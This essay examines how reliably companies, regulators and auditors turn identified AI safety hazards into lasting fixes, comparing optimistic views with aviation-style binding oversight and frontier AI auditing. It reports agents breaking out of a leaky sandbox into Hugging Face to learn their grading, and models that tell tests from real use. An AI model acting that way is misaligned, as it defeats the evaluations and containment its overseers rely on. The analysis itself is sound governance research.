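# How reliably institutions turn identified AI safety problems into effective fixes

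## The steps between finding a hazard and fixing it

AI safety is a field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. Much of what they publish describes problems, such as a chatbot that explains how to commit a crime once the user rephrases the request, or a model that behaves well during testing but differently afterwards. The neighbouring field of AI governance studies the rules and institutions that could make someone deal with such problems. A practical question connecting the two fields is how often a company, regulator or standards body fixes a safety problem that researchers have identified, how long the fix takes, and how long it lasts.

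Some people take a busy research field as a sign that the technology is coming under control, while others conclude from the growing list of known problems it produces that finding problems is much easier than fixing them. To judge between these views, one has to count separately the known problems, those that have a remedy, the remedies that companies have adopted, and the remedies that work.

### Terms and actors

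A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has happened yet. A *flaw* is a specific defect in a product or model that creates a hazard. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers customers a chatbot that runs on an AI company's model (the trained program inside an AI product). When a parent asks in Welsh about a painkiller for a toddler, the chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose. The wrong doses are a hazard, even though no child has been harmed so far. The flaw is the model's poor handling of medical questions in a language that was rare in its training data.

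A *fix* is a change that removes a hazard or lowers its risk (the probability and severity of harm) by a stated amount. A fix that only lowers the risk is a *partial fix*. The pharmacy can stop the chatbot from giving wrong doses by sending every dosing question to a human pharmacist, whereas a filter that catches nine wrong doses in ten is a partial fix. The amount must be stated because a change whose effect nobody has estimated might do nothing.

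A technology is *governable* if institutions can find its serious hazards, reduce them to an accepted level and keep them there. This definition doesn't specify who decides what level is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the University of Oxford, notes that in American aviation a government agency, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI has no equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for validating the risks that developers decide to accept before they release a model.

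*AI developers* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the models, and *deployers* put them to use. The pharmacy chain is a deployer, and a developer that runs its own chatbot is both. *Regulators* are public bodies with legal power to demand changes or keep a product off the market. *Standards bodies*, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical norms that companies follow by choice or because a law refers to them. *Outside researchers* look for hazards on their own initiative, and *auditors* formally review whether a system or organisation meets a given standard or policy. Only developers and deployers can change the product, so everyone else has to persuade or compel one of them.

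### From discovery to upkeep

First, someone has to notice the hazard. In the invented case, a nurse tries the pharmacy's chatbot in Welsh, sees a dose that looks far too high and writes to the company. AI safety research probably does best at this step. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Even so, a search that finds no hazards is weak evidence that none exist. Bengio and colleagues note that "red teams", groups who act as attackers to find weaknesses, often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

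Next, a person with the power to act has to accept that the problem is real and theirs to solve. The nurse's message reaches a customer-service desk, where an employee thanks her and files it. Nothing moves until it reaches the manager who can switch off dosing answers, and that manager may well think the fault lies with the developer. The developer, for its part, may reply that it never offered the model as a source of medical advice. (Risk managers use the phrase "risk acceptance" for something close to the opposite: a decision to live with a risk.)

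The next step is to find a remedy. Safety engineers in older industries rank safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, a fixed order that Ziosi and colleagues take from an international guide for writers of safety standards. Safe design comes first because a property built into the product will probably keep working, whereas a guard can fail and people can ignore a warning. For the pharmacy, safe design would be a chatbot that cannot answer dosing questions, a guard would be the filter, and information would be a line telling parents to check the packet. Some flaws have no full remedy. Developers have so far only lowered the success rate of prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

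Governments, standards bodies and research groups have proposed many remedies. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 of their prominent documents. Only 101 were technical or security measures, and the rest mostly concerned oversight, testing, operating procedures and disclosure. Four of the 13 documents did not link their measures to particular risks. The study did not assess whether any of the 831 measures works, so the total does not show how many fixes are available.

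A fix does nothing until someone adopts it. Suppose the developer releases a corrected model in March, but the pharmacy stays on the old one until September because the new version breaks its stock lookup. Parents still get wrong doses for those six months. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about the whole industry, arguing that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves because adoption varies between developers and settings. In medicine, *From Research-to-Practice* quotes an estimate by the researchers Balas and Boren that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. They also found that nine procedures shown to be effective in landmark trials had rates of use between 17% and about 70%.

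After adopting a fix, an institution has to show that it works. The pharmacy puts the nurse's twenty questions to the new model and gets twenty correct doses. Even if those questions were a random sample of what parents ask, this result would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, the pharmacy would need roughly 3,000 correct answers in a row. The twenty questions were in fact the ones everybody already knew about, so the developer may have trained the new model on them.

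AI adds its own difficulties with testing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers can miss dangerous behaviour. The research organisation FAR.AI listed further weaknesses in current measurement in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), its summary of a meeting that July. One is that some tests use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment.

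The last step is upkeep. A year later, the pharmacy switches to a cheaper model, nobody repeats the Welsh questions, and the adult doses come back. Upkeep can also fail without a switch. Ziosi and colleagues warn that monitoring systems can go out of date as models and users change, and that fragile or reversible measures can create unjustified confidence. A failed fix can be worse than none, because a company that believes it has fixed a hazard may release a product it would otherwise have held back.

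### An illustrative calculation

Losses at each step multiply. The figures that follow are invented and only show the arithmetic. Start with 100 identified hazards, so that discovery has already happened. Suppose that someone with power to act accepts 90% of them, that a remedy exists for 80% of the accepted ones, that companies adopt the remedy in 80% of those cases, and that 80% of the adopted remedies work and go on working. The number of live cases falls from 100 to 90, then to 72, then to about 58, and ends at about 46:

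0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46

No single step looks bad, yet more than half of the identified hazards never get a lasting fix. Proof that a fix works is not a separate factor, because testing changes what people know about the fix without changing the fix itself. Poor testing instead lowers the last factor, the final 80%, because bad fixes stay in place.

Improving just one step has a limited effect. If companies accepted every report, the share of identified hazards that end in a lasting fix would rise from 46% to 51%. For that share to reach 90%, each of the four steps would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

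If more research identified 200 hazards instead of 100 and the rates stayed the same, institutions would fix 92 instead of 46 and leave 108 known hazards open instead of 54. Institutions would be no more reliable, because they would still fix 46% of the hazards identified. In practice the rates might fall, since the same engineers would have twice as many reports to deal with.

### How reliability is measured and misread

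The most common measure is the *closure rate*, the share of identified problems or recommendations that an institution has recorded as dealt with by a given date. Some transport and workplace-safety agencies publish closure rates for their own recommendations. A closure rate counts all problems equally, however much harm each causes. If one hazard out of ten causes 95% of the harm, a company that fixes the other nine reaches a closure rate of 90% but cuts harm by only 5%. Measuring harm directly is better, but the amount of harm also depends on how much people use the product. The pharmacy's wrong doses per month will drop if customers stop using the chatbot, so the useful figure is wrong doses per thousand dosing questions.

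An institution may also close a file without fixing the problem. The pharmacy could add a sentence to its terms of use and mark the nurse's complaint as resolved, but leave the chatbot unchanged. Readers of a closure rate therefore need to know what the institution counted as closing a file.

*Time to fix* runs from the report of a problem to the release or adoption of its fix. Release and adoption can be far apart, as with the pharmacy's six months on the old model. Leaving unresolved cases out of the average distorts the measure more seriously. Suppose a company receives ten reports on one day, fixes four of the flaws after 10 days each, and still has the other six open after 300 days. Its average time to fix, over completed cases, is 10 days. The median over all ten cases is already more than 300 days, because more than half are still open. If the company now fixes one of the old flaws,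 its published average rises from 10 days to 68, even though it has fixed more of the flaws. Statisticians avoid this problem by counting each open case as "at least 300 days" instead of dropping it.

None of these figures include hazards that nobody reports. If researchers in the earlier calculation had found only half of all hazards, the share with a lasting fix would be 23%, so better reporting would at first make the record look worse. Reporting of AI failures is patchy. Ziosi and colleagues observe that it is largely voluntary outside the European Union, under-represents failures on the developers' side, and leans towards high-profile misuse.

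### Evidence on whether AI risk measures work

For AI, most of the numbers that these measures require do not exist. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) comes closest to a count of follow-up. It analyses 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection modelled on aviation safety records and built mainly from news reports. The database's editors tag an incident when a developer or deployer has publicly acknowledged it, and they had tagged 48 of the 962, about 5%. Among incidents added since tagging began, the figure was 5.8%. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even when a large technology company had both built and run the system.

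Ziosi and colleagues rely on this study when they write that only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to visible responses or corrective action. The true rate of repair could be higher or lower than 5%, because companies may acknowledge problems they don't fix, or repair flaws without saying so publicly. Richards and colleagues themselves warn of heavy sampling bias in the database, which depends on what journalists cover. The 5% figure supports only the narrower claim that outsiders can seldom tell from the public record whether anyone acted.

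The broader reviews reach a similar conclusion. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management was still limited. They attributed this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, without which nobody can tell how far current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. Outside checks on whether developers follow their own safety policies are also scarce, and there is no standard form of external audit for them. This doesn't show that the measures fail, and the same review describes general-purpose AI systems as becoming more reliable and secure overall.

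A United Nations scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Some of the missing evidence requires better science. Ziosi and colleagues, who sort the open problems they identify by cause, list the durability of changes made inside a model among the questions on which researchers have not reached a consensus. They classify the weak link between incident reports and corrective action as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but have not yet done it properly.

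## The case that active safety research shows AI can be governed

Because there are so few statistics on how often AI safety problems get fixed, people who expect AI to prove manageable argue from how engineers made earlier technologies safe. They tend to see active safety research as the start of the same process. They reason that researchers find problems, and that these findings lead to tools such as tests that detect hazards and safeguards that reduce them. They expect companies that build AI and people who use it to adopt these tools because they want AI to work, and they expect fixes to result.

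Few people defend the whole chain in those words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that engineers achieve safety through repeated correction, and the psychologist Steven Pinker explains why they would make the effort. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe what the rest of society can do when developers fall short.

### Safety through repeated refinement

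LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI safety with jet engine safety. Airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", he said. He argued that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet and sent it over the ocean untested. If LeCun is right, a long list of AI hazards is weak evidence of danger, because competent people could draw up such a list for any young technology they examined.

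The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes a blunter version, in which LeCun compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He says AI will become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did. He concedes that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, but says they will not wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to his interview saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. The comparison therefore applies only to hazards whose first failures are small enough for people to survive and study.

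LeCun thinks AI's failures will be of that kind. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 2016 post in which he wrote that a machine takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that LeCun had misdescribed the worry. It concerns systems that, without malice on anyone's part, do great damage while pursuing an incompletely specified goal, a mistake that a designer can make without being stupid.

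Events in 2026 have not changed LeCun's view. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called this and similar incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents did what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". *Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction* (Park, 2026), a Korean report, says that in October he told an audience in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets once proper safety standards exist. He added that no all-powerful system can appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually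 across many fields.

"Preventable" implies that a remedy existed. One may well have, but then OpenAI could have used it and did not, which is a problem for the later steps of the argument. Much of LeCun's confidence also concerns machines that nobody has built yet. He told TIME that designers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that, by construction, it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. But on the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* panel, while he still worked at Meta, he said that the first answer to the safety question was to make AI "work well and reliably", and that today's generative AI was "not very controllable". This mattered less to his argument in 2023, because he expected large language models to reach a dead end soon, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models of that type.

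### Why builders would want the fixes

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argued that AI is like any other technology, "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented", and then constantly adjusted for safety. He called the classic disaster stories self-refuting because they depend on people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also depend, he argued, on a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what an instruction meant.

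The history of accident prevention is probably the optimists' best single piece of evidence. Around 1900, Western societies tolerated very high rates of death and mutilation at work, at home and on the roads and railways. As people came to value human life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to justify many regulations, devices and design changes. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

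Pinker credits governments and accident statistics as much as engineers for the fall. AI has had far less government involvement and accident data so far, since reporting of its failures is mostly voluntary. The record shows that a society with good feedback can make dangerous machines much safer, but not whether builders would have done so on their own.

Pinker has kept to this position. In the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), he granted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he distinguished AI safety from AI doom and remained sceptical of forecasts of extinction.

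Narayanan and Kapoor make a more commercial argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, and regulation to address the rest. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and came to lead the industry, while Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell the unit. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. However, three companies are a small sample, and a fourth, Tesla, was also aggressive but had suffered no clear penalty when they wrote. Cruise's decline was also partly due to a regulator's actions, not just market forces.

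They also give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what users see, and market pressure has not corrected them. The profit motive seems to work where a failure is visible and easy to trace, as it is when a car crashes. When a teenager becomes depressed, even researchers disagree about whether a content feed was to blame. The hypothetical pharmacy chatbot is closer to the social media case, since a parent whose toddler falls ill may never connect the illness with the chatbot's answer about painkillers.

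In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues that AI safety will not "take care of itself", because markets and institutions adapt slowly. He is answering a pure form of the commercial argument, which holds that safety is one more capability that improves as companies spend more on it, and that they will spend more as they use AI for more important work. Barak sees some truth in this, because an agent that acts unsafely is not much use to its owner. But he notes that aviation took 50 years to cut its fatality rate roughly a hundredfold. He also cites MD5, a formula that programs use to check whether someone has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996, and practical attacks followed in 2004. Many systems still used it as late as 2020, though few of the people running them can have wanted them to be insecure.

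### How software security absorbed automated flaw-finding

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It discusses computer security, the closest precedent for a research field that mainly produces a growing list of flaws. The internet brought new kinds of attack, such as worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and which caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies began to pay outsiders who reported flaws, a practice called a bug bounty. They also improved browsers and operating systems, tested their software automatically and got better at issuing patches. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

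The discovery of flaws then became largely automatic. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead the program down each possible path. For years, both have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them for free. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools still helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders had the same tools and deeper access to the systems under test, and the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. They ask why the further jump from language models should call for extraordinary government powers if society has already absorbed one jump to superhuman flaw-finding.

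Kapoor and Narayanan make a good argument against the assumption that more known flaws must mean more danger. They acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think it plausible that government action would have reduced the harm in those years. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk, because these often lack the staff to defend themselves.

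The precedent also relies on infrastructure that someone had to build first. Barak notes in passing that new methods of finding software flaws would not help without a system for sending out digitally signed patches. A patch usually corrects a particular piece of code, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such repairs to prevent misuse of AI models. In their 2025 essay, they call training models to refuse harmful requests "extremely brittle" and say the limitation is probably permanent, since a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster.

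Their optimism therefore rests on *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, and does not require a repaired model. For fraudulent emails, resilience means spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. A hazard can be governed this way even when the flaw that produces it remains, much as the pharmacy can send dosing questions to a human pharmacist without changing the model.

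Resilience, however, needs many institutions to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor are critical of governments' record. In 2025 they cited the long-standing complaint that governments are "massively underinvesting" in protection against disasters such as pandemics. By May 2026 they were calling government policy on resilience "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete action from the American federal government even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a political system with too many veto points and too much procedure, in which a president can restrict a few AI companies more easily than dozens of agencies can cooperate. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes resilience as "the most neglected component today" among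 the defences against AI risks.

### What safety research has supplied

The first two steps of the optimists' argument, from research to findings and from findings to tools, have good support. Researchers have built tests for dangerous behaviour, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that checks for deception are already a standard part of evaluating powerful models. They doubt that safety training prevents deliberate misuse, but they credit it with reducing harmful and biased output and consider it instrumental in making language models fit for sale. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools and found security problems in open-source software more effectively.

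LeCun told TIME that automatic systems had caught about 25% of hate speech on Facebook five years earlier and that the figure had since risen to 95%, which he credited to models that handle many languages. That is a large improvement on a real hazard. But the 95% may not cover all hate speech on the platform, because Meta's published measure of this kind counts only the hate speech the company acted on and leaves out posts that nobody caught.

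The clearest example of an available remedy comes from AI *control*, the study of measures that limit what an agent can do even if it tries to misbehave. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conclude in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They add that control is not a solved problem and that methods that work for today's agents may fail with more capable ones.

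Safety remains a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that it made up about 2% of the AI research published between 2017 and 2022. That estimate is several years old and leaves out work that companies don't publish. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, 72% of whom wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on risks, but they complain that the field concentrates on what models could do and knows strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use them.

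### How much the existence of research proves

Active safety research is strong evidence that AI can be governed only if such research is much more likely when AI can be governed than when it can't. The difference is probably small, because people study what alarms them, funders pay for work on unsolved problems, and companies have reasons to be seen working on safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. That much fear would sustain a research field whether or not the problem could be solved.

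Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Take a person who thinks it equally likely that AI is governable and that it is not. Suppose that a busy safety field would exist in 95% of the worlds where AI is governable and in 85% of those where it is not. On learning that the field exists, this person should raise the probability of governability from 50% to about 53%:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

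A good repair record would be far more informative. Suppose companies and regulators would fix most known hazards promptly in 60% of the governable worlds but in only 20% of the others. Evidence of such a record would move the same person to 75%:

0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.75

The ratio between the two likelihoods determines how much each piece of evidence should change a person's estimate. It is about 1.1 for the existence of a research field and 3 for a good repair record, so a sceptic who starts at 20% would rise to 22% on the first alone, or to 43% on the second alone. On the same assumptions, the even-handed person would fall from 50% to 33% given a poor repair record, or to 25% if there were no safety field. A research field may therefore be close to necessary for governing AI, even though its existence is weak evidence that AI can be governed.

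An optimist could object that 85% is too high, since researchers would lose heart and leave if the problem were hopeless. Lowering the figure to 60% brings the result to 61%. To match the repair record's 75%, it would have to fall to about 32%, which means that most ungovernable technologies would attract no busy safety field. That is hard to believe. Seismologists have studied earthquakes for more than a century without learning to predict them, and they have not given up. (Building codes have saved many lives in the meantime, which is a point for resilience.)

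Defenders of the optimistic view have a better reply, which is that they were always relying on what the research finds, not merely on its existence. A paper showing that a safeguard cuts the success rate of attacks from 50% to 5%, and that the result holds when outsiders try to break it, is much more likely if the hazard is tractable. If, again using invented numbers, such a result would appear in 70% of worlds where AI can be governed and 35% of worlds where it can't, it would raise a reader's confidence that AI can be governed from 50% to 67%.

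This reply is correct, so the optimist has to argue from the content of the research rather than the number of papers, and that content includes discouraging results. Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that refusal training is inherently brittle, for example, counts against governing misuse through the model itself. Even the encouraging results mostly concern whether a remedy exists. A laboratory test cannot show that a company will adopt the safeguard or keep it switched on when it slows the product down.

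Writing about the 2026 incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, before public release. They now call for investment in better control methods for more capable agents, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies to make sure that staff adopt those tools. The last two recommendations imply that research findings do not become fixes automatically.

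They remain cautiously optimistic that, with the right investments and policies, control can keep pace with what AI agents can do. This is partly because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm, which gives institutions something to learn from before the stakes rise. The reasoning assumes that progress stays continuous. Narayanan (2026) said in his July keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

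## The case that binding oversight turns findings into fixes

Supporters of binding oversight think that companies reliably repair known hazards when people outside the firm can establish what went wrong, publish it and order a repair. They would not rely on companies to take the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor expected of them. They draw on the experience of older dangerous industries, above all nuclear power and aviation. American aviation is the easiest example to follow, because separate institutions handle most of the steps and leave a public record.

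### From a crash to a binding order

On 4 September 2022 a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter, a small seaplane, dived into the water near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the wreckage and found that a clamp nut had unscrewed inside the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. The wire ring that should have locked the nut in place was missing. When the nut unscrewed, the pilot lost control of the plane's pitch.

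The board is separate from the Department of Transportation and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the department's aviation regulator. The NTSB explains in an older guide that its investigators often have to examine the regulator's role in an accident. Manufacturers and airlines lend the board experts because it needs their technical knowledge. But under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, these companies take no part in the analysis or in writing the report, and their lawyers cannot join the investigation.

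The NTSB tries to finish investigations within 12 to 24 months (*The Investigative Process*), but it can make recommendations earlier. On 27 October, the NTSB (2022) urged the FAA and its Canadian counterpart to make every DHC-3 operator immediately check for the lock ring. Viking Air, which held the aircraft's design certificate, had recommended the same check to operators the day before.

The NTSB cannot order anyone to act on a recommendation, but the Secretary of Transportation has to answer it. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must include a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses, and the board publishes each recommendation and reply in a free database. An order by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) shortens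 the deadline to 30 days for urgent cases. It also directs the department's agencies to meet NTSB staff at least quarterly and to report serious disagreements to the department's leaders, including those over the cost of regulation. The section of Title 49 that requires the Secretary to answer places no such duty on a manufacturer that receives a recommendation.

The board then tracks each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years. In the meantime it grades the recipients' responses, and they don't always comply. *Aviation Recommendations*, a list from PHMSA, the federal regulator of hazardous cargo, includes the grade "Open Unacceptable Response". According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed three recommendations to the Otter's manufacturer on 15 April 2026. By then the company had made the lock ring a single-use part, warned operators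 about unapproved seals that made assembly harder, and rewritten its maintenance instructions.

The FAA can compel a fix by issuing an *airworthiness directive*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that these are legally enforceable rules and anyone who flies an aircraft that doesn't meet them breaks the law. Manufacturers must report defects they learn of and design the correction. The FAA normally invites public comment first, but it can skip that step when the danger is imminent. It did so for the Otter, publishing *Airworthiness Directives; Viking Air Limited* (2022) on 2 November, six days after the NTSB's recommendation. The magazine Flying reported that operators had ten hours of flight time to inspect the ring and had to send the FAA their results.

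An inspection only lowers the risk, since a ring can go missing afterwards. In August 2025 the FAA replaced the directive with one that requires repeated inspections until the owner fits a second device to hold the nut, according to PolicyRisk's *A Tiny Lock Ring Gets a Big FAA Safety Check* (2025). The FAA required the partial fix about two months after the crash, and the more lasting one after three years.

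The Otter also provides a counterexample. In January 2018, Canada's regulator issued a directive about a separate problem in the aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface that raises or lowers the nose. AIN's *Emergency AD on Otters Follows Fatal Accident* (2022) reports that the FAA issued its emergency order more than four years later, after several new reports of cracks. The FAA had the power to act throughout. The 90-day duty to answer did not apply, because it covers NTSB recommendations and not warnings from a foreign regulator.

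All of this starts with an accident or a known defect, but American aviation has a separate system for near misses. It began after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., in December 1974. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to pilots at other airlines.

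Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety incidents to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA pays for the system and spares people who report within ten days from fines or the loss of a licence, if they meet certain conditions. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Nobody is required to act on the alerts, so the system mainly improves the discovery of problems.

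### Auditors inside AI companies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern treaties and rivalry between states. A newer group deals with domestic safety rules and borrows risk thresholds, oversight agencies, incident reporting and liability law from nuclear power, often alongside examples from aviation and finance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic that proven methods will carry over to AI. This optimism is weak evidence that they will, because Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI and so probably left out scholars who found nothing worth borrowing.

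These authors disagree about who should oversee AI companies. Several want a single public body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Others, such as Stein and colleagues, would let private auditors check a company's governance and security but have a public body take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors the main role, under public supervision. It doubts that governments can hire enough specialists or adapt quickly enough to do the work themselves.

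The proposal calls for investigations like the NTSB's, but before an accident happens. Auditors would see confidential information about *frontier* developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at most about a year behind the best. They would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet the law, its own policies and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the firm. For example, a public chatbot may be well guarded while staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions.

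An audit's value depends on what the auditors could see, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
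| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models; any relevant process or member of staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

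"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and places the best existing practice at AAL-1, the lowest. One of its examples is a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leaders, and it considers the top two levels not yet feasible. Until they are, auditors will have to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

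Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny leads to fixes. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. But the developers took part voluntarily, so the example is better evidence for outside access than for binding oversight. It also doesn't show how many findings the developers ignored.

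The proposal includes a public tracker, similar to the NTSB's database, that would show each company's policies, auditor and latest audit conclusions. Its enforcement is weaker than what the FAA provides in aviation. An auditor can recommend a fix and refuse to give a good report, but cannot take a model out of service. Pressure to act would come from insurers, customers and governments that decline to buy unaudited systems, and perhaps later from a law that makes audits compulsory. Even then, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, existing rules mostly require companies to have a safety policy and set few requirements for its content. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company follows a weak policy. A closer copy of the American aviation system would require developers to respond publicly to each recommendation by a deadline, and would let a regulator turn the important ones into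 orders.

Critics of auditing can point to finance. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has very few potential clients, so the risk of capture by industry is high. They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that staff wait before moving between auditor and client, and that a supervisory body inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. This body would resemble the board that the United States created for financial auditors after Enron, and many of its members would come from outside both industries. They concede that financial auditing still has conflicts of interest after those reforms. They would prefer to stop companies paying their auditors directly, but they have not settled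 who would pay instead. Letting companies certify themselves has also failed, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

A related danger is that companies comply only on paper. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when officials and operators could satisfy formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. Kierans and colleagues therefore ask for documents showing active engagement with risks and the reasons for each trade-off. That is a partial answer at best, since a firm could write empty accounts of its engagement too. Brundage and colleagues have a better answer in AAL-2, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff about how they really make decisions.

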